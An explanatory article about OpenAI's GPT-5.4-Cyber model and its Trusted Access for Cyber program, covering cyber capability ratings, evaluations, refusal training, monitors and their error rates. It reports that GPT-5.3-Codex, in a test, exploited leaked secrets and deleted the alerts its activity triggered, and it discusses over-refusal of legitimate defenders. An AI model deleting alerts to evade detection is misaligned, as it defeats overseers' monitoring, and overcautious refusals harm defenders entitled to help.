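# GPT-5.4-Cyber and the expansion of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program

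## What OpenAI announced and the terms needed to follow it

GPT-5.4-Cyber is an AI model for computer security work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made it by training GPT-5.4, one of its general-purpose language models, to carry out security requests that its other models decline. OpenAI released it on April 14, 2026, at first only to security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted.

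In the same announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a program that began as a pilot on February 5. TAC loosens the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models for users who verify their identity. OpenAI planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and to hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Everyone approved for TAC gets OpenAI's existing models with fewer interruptions from safeguards, but only customers in the highest tiers, who undergo further checks, get GPT-5.4-Cyber. The two offers are easy to confuse, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, called the announcement "difficult to follow".

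One week earlier, on April 7, the rival developer Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's plan as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) compared Anthropic's "roughly 40 organizations" with OpenAI's thousands of defenders and called OpenAI's rollout broader. However, the thousands were a target for TAC as a whole, and OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for GPT-5.4-Cyber itself.

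### A flaw in a file-sharing program

Suppose a company runs a file-sharing program on a server. An employee types a file name, and the program sends back that file from a folder of shared documents. But the programmer forgot to check the names people type, so someone who enters a name containing the instruction "go up one folder" can fetch files from elsewhere on the server, including one that holds passwords.

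The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a system's security. One of the definitions listed by NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weaknesses that someone might trigger by accident. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw, in this case a short script that sends the crafted name and saves the response. Attackers often need more than one exploit. If the stolen passwords only let the intruder log in as an ordinary user, exploiting a second flaw, in the server's operating system, may give the intruder full control. Security researchers call such a sequence an exploit chain.

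A researcher writes a proof of concept, an exploit cut down to a demonstration, to convince the developer that the flaw is real. It might fetch a harmless text file that the researcher put outside the shared folder. The developer then writes a patch, a correction that makes the program reject such names, and runs the proof of concept again to confirm that it now fails. The patch protects only the customers who install it, so attackers can still use the flaw for some time after the patch exists.

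Anthropic uses "zero-day" for a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, and NIST's entry for *zero day attack* is close to that. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out several competing senses. If the developer learns of the file-sharing flaw on Monday and a stranger publishes the details on Thursday, before the patch is ready, the flaw is a zero-day in the sense that no fix existed when it became public, but not in the sense that the developer was unaware of it. Two companies' counts of zero-days may therefore not measure the same thing.

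The flaw is easier to find with the program's source code, the form in which programmers write and read software. A tool called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Customers who buy the file-sharing program usually receive only the binary. A reviewer with the source code could find the missing check by reading the lines that handle file names, but a reviewer with only the binary has to reconstruct those lines from the machine instructions. This slow, specialized work is called binary reverse engineering, and OpenAI listed it among the abilities of GPT-5.4-Cyber. Defenders need it particularly for analyzing malware, because the makers of malware do not release their source code.

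The company might also hire specialists to attack its server and report how far they got, which is called a penetration test. Red teaming is a broader exercise in which the testers act as a real adversary would. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, explained that such work is awkward for AI developers because testers use the same methods as attackers. Testers, unlike attackers, have permission. Under the rules that OpenAI had in force in November 2026, users in its program could work only on systems that they owned, operated or had explicit authorization to test.

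Outside researchers who find a flaw on their own initiative usually report it privately to the developer and withhold the details until a fix is available, a practice called coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC says the aims of responding to vulnerabilities are to limit attackers' advantage, reduce the number of vulnerable copies in use as fast as possible, and lessen the effect of attacks on the copies that remain. Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure in April for unpatched flaws. It published only a cryptographic hash of each, which hides the details but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew on that date.

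OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later relative of GPT-5.4-Cyber, to study V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could use together. The first made V8 skip a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, which could let an attacker read or overwrite other objects' memory. The second could let an attacker escape the enclosure that V8 builds around that memory. The researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the first flaw, cataloged as CVE-2026-15903.

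### Why the request does not show who is asking

OpenAI began the TAC pilot in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of the problem the program is supposed to solve. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of responsible patching or a step toward breaking into a system.

The developer of the file-sharing program might well type those words the day before a release. So might a thief who has copied the code, or anyone at all if the code is public. The same answer would be useful to all of them: the line where the check is missing, and what someone could do because of it. The word "my" doesn't show who is asking, because the model can't check who owns the code. Later requests in the conversation may not show it either. Even a request for a working exploit, which sounds like an attacker's, could come from a developer who needs one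 to test the patch or a penetration tester who needs one to do the job.

This kind of knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defense and attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), a report on that model's tests and safeguards, divides cyber requests into three groups. Low-risk dual-use requests have an evident legitimate or educational purpose, such as asking why programs should check file names. High-risk dual-use requests involve activities such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include stealing credentials or data from other people's systems. Even harmful actions can't be identified from the text of a request alone, because a script that would be a crime to run against a stranger's server may be routine work on one's own.

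If an AI company refuses cybersecurity requests that might be malicious, it turns defenders away, but if it answers them, it helps some attackers. Through Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), OpenAI tries to avoid this tradeoff by learning more about the person making the request.

### Refusals, monitors and fine-tuning

A language model's output depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets through training. In safety training, the developer gives the model many sample requests and reinforces the responses it wants, which are help in some cases and refusal in others. This training changes the parameters, so the tendency to refuse is part of the model wherever it runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model of February 2026, to decline clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. For high-risk dual-use requests, OpenAI trained it to "safe-complete",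 or give as much help as possible without the risky details. A model's refusal boundary is the line between the requests it carries out and those it declines.

Monitors are separate programs that read what goes into the model and what comes out. In OpenAI's February design, a fast classifier checked whether a text was about cybersecurity. If it was, a second model assigned it to a risk group and judged whether the user could safely see it. OpenAI could send risky traffic to a less capable model, and accounts that kept triggering the monitor risked a warning, restrictions or a ban.

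OpenAI's figures from August show that a model's trained refusals can block most high-risk requests even without outside safeguards. The company tested its models on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building an exploit chain. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% for approved users, for whom OpenAI had removed the outside safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Because the test was designed to measure refusals of unusually risky requests, the gap between the two models would be smaller in ordinary security work, where OpenAI reported that removing the outside safeguards did help.

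OpenAI produced the Cyber models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning can change how well a model does a task and which requests it declines. OpenAI said that both changed in GPT-5.4-Cyber. It wrote in its May post *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that training had mainly made the first preview of the next Cyber model more permissive, and that it did not expect large gains in skill.

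OpenAI illustrated the layers in that May post with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When asked for a proof of concept, GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards returned a warning or offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with TAC wrote the exploit. When asked to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 with TAC offered only defensive checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack and tested it on a local copy. So OpenAI can relax a monitor for one account and leave it on for another, but it made a second model to remove the trained refusals, and it has to control who can use that model.

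### Zero Data Retention and know-your-customer checks

Some business customers have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention (ZDR), under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Banks and hospitals want this because they handle confidential data, as does a security firm whose prompts describe its clients' unpatched flaws.

The drawback is that misuse may show only across many requests. A user might ask in one prompt how the file-sharing program handles names, in another where servers commonly keep passwords, and in a third for a script that contacts a long list of addresses. Each prompt could pass by itself. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the automated checks compatible with ZDR judged each interaction individually. OpenAI therefore warned in April that access to its more permissive models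 might come with limits on ZDR, especially for customers who reach the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI can see even less about the user and their purpose. In August it previewed a remedy called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks take their name from banking, where banks must establish a client's identity before opening an account. According to Willison, individuals who applied to TAC in April submitted a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. OpenAI had already introduced ID verification in 2025 for organizations that wanted its advanced models. Its reason, quoted in Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, was that "a small minority of developers" deliberately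 broke its rules.

An ID check can establish who someone is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular server. The check can also fail, and OpenAI acknowledged in February that its verification vendor might make mistakes and that banned users might return under new identities. It therefore kept monitoring verified users.

### Events from February to December 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates models High and, above that, Critical. Both words appear in the list.

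- February 5: OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as High for cyber capability, and began the TAC pilot.
- March 5: OpenAI released GPT-5.4, by the date in VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* (2026).
- April 7: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- April 14: OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber and expanded TAC.
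- April 16: In OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company named the first participants and said that US and British government testers had the model.
- About April 23: OpenAI released GPT-5.5.
- April 29: OpenAI published its action plan, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026).
- May 7: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.
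- June 22: OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber and expanded its defense program Daybreak, as OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) records.
- July: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- August 7: OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a coming model, it wrote in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
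- August 10: OpenAI divided Daybreak into two access tiers, Blue and Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- August 19: OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing.
- October 1: Deadline for existing individual users to add a hardware security key or lose access.
- October 6: Anthropic expanded its own verification program for security professionals, with three access tiers.
- November 5: OpenAI announced OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model rated Critical according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).
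- Start of December: TAC continued under the name Daybreak with three Cyber models, and GPT-5.4-Cyber was no longer among them.

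## February and March 2026: how OpenAI came to rate its models High for cyber capability

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on the day it first treated a model as High for cyber capability. The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy aimed at severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware mostly fall below that level. OpenAI is concerned with sustained campaigns, such as espionage or the disruption of essential services, in which AI could reduce the people, time or money attackers need.

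### The thresholds

A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The policy names two ways in which a model could do so:

- It automates end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets. In other words, the model takes an attack from the first step to the final goal, and the victim is an organization with sensible defenses.
- It automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that would be of use in a real attack. People might still plan and run the attack itself.

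A model needs to meet only one of the criteria to be rated High. For example, a model that could reliably find and exploit flaws in widely used server software might qualify even if it could not run an intrusion on its own.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* described High models slightly differently, as ones that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion is a lower bar than automating one.

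A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The 2025 policy required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

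The rating is partly a matter of judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and any other evidence, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The policy calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI later gave vetted customers a model closer to that version, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

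### A rating given as a precaution

When OpenAI published the policy in April 2025, it believed that none of its models could pose a severe cyber risk, even without safeguards. By December it was planning as though each new model might reach High. One reason was that its models' scores on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gave another reason, that models could work on their own for longer, which makes it practical to try many approaches until one succeeds.

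GPT-5.3-Codex followed on February 5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the model was the first that the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but applied the rating because it could not rule out the possibility.

That conclusion follows from how OpenAI uses its tests. The company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack toward a goal, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It assigned one test to each skill. A High model should do well on all three, so a poor result on any one is a reason to withhold the rating. Good results on all three remove that reason but do not prove that a model is High, because OpenAI considers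 the tests easier than real operations.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on March 5, applied the same reasoning to GPT-5.4, tested in its "Thinking" version. This extended the cyber safeguards from a coding model to a general-purpose one. Because the rule is cautious, OpenAI may restrict a model that is less dangerous than its rating implies, and the restrictions also hinder defenders.

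### Three tests for three skills

OpenAI tests how well a model finds and exploits flaws with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system or analyze a program to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI used public challenges in areas such as web applications, cryptography and reverse engineering, and reported results only for those that its in-house expert judged to be of professional difficulty. A solution had to combine at least two exploitation steps. The model worked on a Linux computer with common security tools and attempted each challenge 16 times. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

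OpenAI used CVE-Bench to test how consistently the model could find real flaws in web applications. The benchmark is named after the CVE catalog of publicly known vulnerabilities and contains 40 tasks, each built around one flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of them because it had technical trouble with the rest. The model received a general description of the goal but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it had to examine the application from outside, over the network. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward, but the company cared about consistency because failed attempts cost money and give defenders more chances to notice. It gave the model three attempts at each task and reported the average success rate of a single attempt.

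To test end-to-end operations, OpenAI built the Cyber Range, a set of simulated computer networks. Each of its 15 scenarios gives the model an attacker's goal, which it must reach by making a plan, finding weaknesses and combining them. Some scenarios involve moving from one machine to another inside a company's network. Others require the model to study an unfamiliar program, work over an unreliable connection or avoid detection. The model attempts each scenario 16 times and passes if at least one attempt succeeds.

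### How one success in sixteen becomes a pass

The Cyber Range gives the same mark to a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts and to one that succeeds every time. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding in any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of passing the scenario is

1 − (1 − *p*)^16

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts therefore has a 56% chance of passing. At 10% the chance is 81%, and at 25% it is 99%. A score of 80% on the Cyber Range means the model solved 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once, not that it succeeds in 80% of its attempts.

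Counting a single success as a pass is reasonable because an attacker may be able to try again, and one success shows that a model has the ability, which is what a precautionary test needs to detect. But real defenders may notice the first failures and shut the attacker out. The rule also doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds, and consistency is one of the three skills OpenAI considers necessary. Only CVE-Bench measures consistency directly, using fairly simple flaws.

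### What OpenAI's tests found

The Cyber Range showed the largest change. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 scenarios (53.33%), GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 (80%) and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 (73.33%). OpenAI thought several of GPT-5.3-Codex's new passes were real advances. In one, the model had to realize that a server was running a modified program, find a copy and reverse engineer it before it could break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI supplied the memory addresses. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex found a recently published flaw by probing the service, without web access. OpenAI had expected the model to look the flaw up online.

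GPT-5.3-Codex also found weaknesses OpenAI had left in the test by mistake. In two scenarios it used secrets exposed by the test's logging service, and in one it also deleted the alerts its activity had set off. OpenAI closed the gaps and ran both scenarios again. The model then solved one as intended and failed the other, which tests whether it can evade detection.

On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, too few to show much. Such a small gap is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.2-Codex was not rated High because it lacked operational consistency. The case for a real change between the two models depends much more on the Cyber Range results.

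The capture-the-flag results are less clear. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional challenges, but in its launch post it gave the newer model a score of 77.6% and the older one 67.4%. The post does not give the number of attempts, so OpenAI may have counted successes differently in the two places.

GPT-5.4, the base model of GPT-5.4-Cyber, scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.3-Codex, on two of the three tests. It did worse on CVE-Bench and passed one fewer scenario on the Cyber Range. The Cyber Range gap could easily be chance, because a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at a scenario will still fail all 16 attempts nearly one time in five. OpenAI described the two models' results as closely matched. When it chose GPT-5.4 as the basis for a security model in April, GPT-5.4 had no clear lead in hacking skill on OpenAI's own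 tests.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber skills, evaluated both models shortly before release. Each of its "atomic" challenges isolates one kind of task: network attack simulation (common attacks on connected systems), vulnerability research and exploitation (finding flaws and writing exploits), or evasion (getting past monitoring and other defenses). The model could take up to 1,000 turns per challenge. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite its instructions, and Irregular then told it to continue.

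The percentages below are average success rates across attempts, so a rare success adds little to them.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 68% | 100% | 86% | 88% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 80% | 72% | 73% |
| Evasion | 52% | 53% | 53% | 48% |
| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | not reported | 1 | 0 | 5 of 11 |

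On the atomic challenges, which test single tasks, GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or outperformed the two newer models, although OpenAI had not rated it High. The setup may explain part of the difference, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool and the GPT-5.2 models in its own software. Still, these results provide little evidence that hacking skill rose broadly in early 2026.

The longer scenarios do show a change. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of simulated attacks based on decisions that attackers made in real incidents. Irregular builds new environments for them so that a model can't rely on published solutions. Some include simulated employees who may become suspicious and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. The model has to choose between paths, respect constraints and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular designed the test because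 models that handle separate tasks well often fail when they have to put them in order. It concedes that no simulation fully reproduces a working organization and its defenders.

GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of these challenges. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11, which Irregular interpreted as a sign of greater ability in long operations. But its average success rate was 11%, or 9% according to OpenAI in April. If each challenge counts equally, GPT-5.4 succeeded in about a fifth to a quarter of its attempts at the five it solved. Under the Cyber Range's scoring rule, the same performance would score 45%.

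### What the tests leave out

OpenAI acknowledged large gaps in its tests. Capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths and don't show whether a model can organize a campaign or adapt to an opponent. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whereas flaws in operating systems are often more useful to attackers. The Cyber Range has no active defenders to detect and stop an intrusion. The best route is also easier to find there than in a real network, where years of use leave behind old files, forgotten accounts and other distractions.

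These gaps make the tests easier than attacking a defended company. But OpenAI also treats its results as a lower bound, because better tools, longer runs or further training might bring out abilities the tests missed. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 met the definition of High.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), a position paper, objects more broadly that risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage it would help them do. In its case study of models used as cybersecurity assistants, the models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate, and the paper rated the risk as moderate. The objection means that a High rating doesn't estimate how many attacks will follow, but it doesn't make OpenAI's precaution unreasonable, since attackers' behavior is hard to predict before a release.

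### How quickly the scores aged

Later models scored higher. GPT-5.5, released in April, passed 14 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios and solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges. By July, models were solving most of the original capture-the-flag challenges so reliably that OpenAI replaced them with 63 harder ones, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. By then, OpenAI no longer listed the Cyber Range among its tests.

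Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated the model Critical in September. Astra succeeded in every attempt at network attack simulation and vulnerability research. Its success rate in evasion was only 52%, four points above GPT-5.4's, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

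## February and March 2026: the filters that also stopped defenders, and the first Trusted Access pilot

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI combined safety training, a monitor and reviews of accounts that the monitor often flagged. OpenAI expected these safeguards to catch some legitimate security work too, so it opened the TAC pilot alongside them.

### Three categories of cyber content

The safeguards all relied on one classification, which OpenAI based on a study of how sustained attack campaigns could cause severe harm. Its main categories are these:

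| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual-use | Requests with a legitimate or educational use that could still help an attacker | A student asks for an explanation of a published security advisory |
| High-risk dual-use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research that the model carries out on its own, large-scale scanning, or the use of attack tools on hardened systems, but no data theft, malware or damage | A developer asks the model to search the company's own program for unknown flaws |
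| Harmful action | Unauthorized or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing credentials or data, or chaining exploits | Someone asks the model to copy customer files from a competitor's server |

OpenAI banned harmful actions, restricted high-risk dual-use help and allowed the low-risk kind. It acknowledged that experts may disagree about borderline cases.

Small additions can move a request from one category to another. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives four versions of a request to scan a private program. Checking it for syntax errors is no use to an attacker. Checking it for common web vulnerabilities might show an attacker where to start. If the model also writes exploits for the vulnerabilities it finds, it does the main technical work of an attack. If it then looks for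 targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the testing company Irregular, propose that developers judge a request by its technical content and ignore its stated purpose, because users can lie. Their framework also considers how much the request would help a defender and how often legitimate users make it. They found that three leading models refused a request with one introduction but carried it out with another, although the requested actions were identical.

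### One request through the safeguards

Suppose the developer of the file-sharing program asks GPT-5.3-Codex to search the code for unknown flaws and write a script that demonstrates any it finds.

The first safeguard is the model's own training, which OpenAI described in two ways that don't quite agree. According to one passage, the model completes dual-use requests and holds back only on unauthorized destructive actions, while according to another, it leaves the risky details out of high-risk dual-use answers. So the developer might get the script, or only a description of the flaw and advice on fixing it.

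Meanwhile, the fast topic classifier screens for cyber content. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such content in a sample that resembled real traffic. It can be inclusive because it only passes text on to a second model. The second model never checks what the classifier misses, although a plainly dangerous request may be easier to recognize than the average cyber question.

The second model, the reasoning monitor, reads the prompt, the commands GPT-5.3-Codex runs and its responses. The monitor would probably classify the developer's request as high-risk dual-use, because GPT-5.3-Codex is searching for flaws on its own and writing an exploit. In February, OpenAI could respond by sending some of the developer's traffic to a less capable model or inviting the developer to apply for trusted access.

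The flag also counted toward the account's record. Once an account had drawn enough attention, OpenAI used automated analysis, and in some high-risk cases a human reviewer, to assess how much harm its activity could cause and what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI looked for signs such as steady escalation toward harmful requests. For companies building products on the model, it planned an optional label for each end user, so it could act against one person without cutting off the company's other customers.

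OpenAI called account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained" and expected the monitor to flag some important and valuable uses. Security professionals, like anyone else who logged in, had the model's cyber capabilities by default. They had to verify their identity to keep access only if they often used the high-risk capabilities.

### How often the monitor was wrong

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on examples that cybersecurity experts had labeled by hand. It published the monitor's recall, which is the share of risky texts it flags, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. "Risky" includes high-risk dual-use content and harmful actions. The last three columns below are calculated from recall and precision for every 1,000 flags.

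| Text | Recall | Precision | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Risky texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 371 | 629 | about 106 |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 241 | 759 | about 30 |

The monitor correctly flagged 371 risky user prompts, 77.8% of the total. That means there were about 477 risky prompts (371 ÷ 0.778), and the monitor missed about 106. It made nearly twice as many wrong flags as correct ones. With model responses, it missed fewer risky texts, but more than three-quarters of its flags were wrong.

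OpenAI accepted low precision in exchange for high recall, and said that its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work by accident. The test was also deliberately hard. It included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and examples on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual-use. The monitor would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary prompts, but that doesn't mean a larger share of its flags would be right.

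### Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

Precision depends on how common risky content is as well as on the quality of the monitor. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which introduces a dataset for detecting phishing websites, states the relationship. With the letters changed, it is

precision = *r*·*p* / (*r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

where *r* is recall, *p* is the base rate (the share of all texts that are risky), and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the monitor wrongly flags). The top of the fraction is the correct flags. The bottom is all flags, correct and wrong.

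As an example with assumed numbers, let recall be 78%, let the monitor wrongly flag 2% of harmless prompts, and let one prompt in 1,000 be risky:

precision = (0.78 × 0.001) / (0.78 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8%

Out of a million prompts, 1,000 would be risky. The monitor would catch 780 of them and miss 220, and it would also flag 19,980 harmless ones. A reviewer would see about 26 false alarms for every real case, even though the monitor classified 98% of harmless prompts correctly.

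A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on defenses against deceptive messages and calls, considers a defense that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with one harmless interaction in 1,000. It calculates that this defense would reach 47.4% precision at the same base rate, so more than half of its interventions would still be mistakes.

The topic classifier may help too, because it removes most ordinary conversations before they reach the reasoning monitor. If one in 100 of the remaining prompts were risky, the assumed error rates would give a precision of about 28%. The false-positive rate would probably be higher than assumed, though, because harmless security questions resemble harmful ones more than questions about recipes or taxes do.

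OpenAI's published figures don't show which of these cases is closest to reality. They omit both the monitor's false-positive rate and the share of test prompts that were risky, which is needed to calculate it. If one in five was risky, the monitor wrongly flagged 33% of the others; if one in twenty was, it wrongly flagged about 7%. Neither rate would necessarily hold for ordinary prompts.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much the choice of harmless examples affects the measured performance of detectors for attacks that take over AI agents. At an assumed attack rate of 2% of runs, one detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary, 7.6% when about a quarter were deliberately confusing, and 3.9% when all were. So OpenAI's 37.1% describes the monitor's performance on a particular test set, and the figure for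 everyday use could be higher or lower.

A more accurate monitor would still not solve the problem for defenders. The developer's request is high-risk dual-use, so the monitor is correct to flag it. Even a perfect monitor would routinely flag a penetration tester who writes exploits for a living. Because the monitor identifies the kind of content and not the user's intent, there is a case for checking the user as well.

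### Refusals in a real defensive exercise

Refusals were already hindering defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, even though all of them came from defenders in an approved exercise.

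The models refused requests for help with urgent work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them) and 34.3% of requests about malware, but no requests to analyze logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, using a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a phrase. Students who explain themselves may be asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues also rewrote the refused prompts without the claim, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them.

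That distrust is reasonable, because an attacker can easily type that they are authorized. If saying so reliably got them help, all attackers would do it. A claim of authorization is useful only if someone can check it outside the conversation.

The study is better evidence that models confuse defense with attack than of how often OpenAI's 2026 models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, did so. It tested three models, all from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. The study identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and it counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Judging by the reported rates, only about one prompt in 20 contained the attack-related words, so results for subgroups of those prompts rest on few examples.

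### The February pilot

The pilot offered three routes. Individuals could verify their identity on the ChatGPT website. Enterprises could ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team by default. Researchers and teams that needed more capable or more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only program, whose participants OpenAI described in April as "a limited set of organizations". The idea of giving selected defenders a more permissive model therefore predates GPT-5.4-Cyber.

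OpenAI listed six kinds of work that the program supported:

- penetration testing
- red teaming
- finding, assessing and exploiting vulnerabilities
- security testing, including research into how attackers evade or bypass detection
- reverse engineering of malware
- cryptographic research

The list includes exploitation and evasion, which sound like attacks, because testers need to do both. The work still had to be defensive and authorized. Participants could not steal data, make or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests, even if they called it research. A user with permission to test one system could not go beyond it. Those who often asked for help with harmful actions could lose their access.

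These rules suited the developer of the file-sharing program, who could ask for an exploit to test the patch once verified. The rules barred the developer from using it on a customer's server without the customer's permission, but an identity check can't confirm that permission. OpenAI added further checks on users' work as defenders when it introduced new tiers in April.

OpenAI gave two reasons for starting early. First, restrictions meant to prevent harm had slowed people acting in good faith. Second, it expected many other developers to offer models with strong cyber skills soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's restrictions would then do less and less to stop attackers, while the benefit to defenders would depend on how quickly they adopted the tools.

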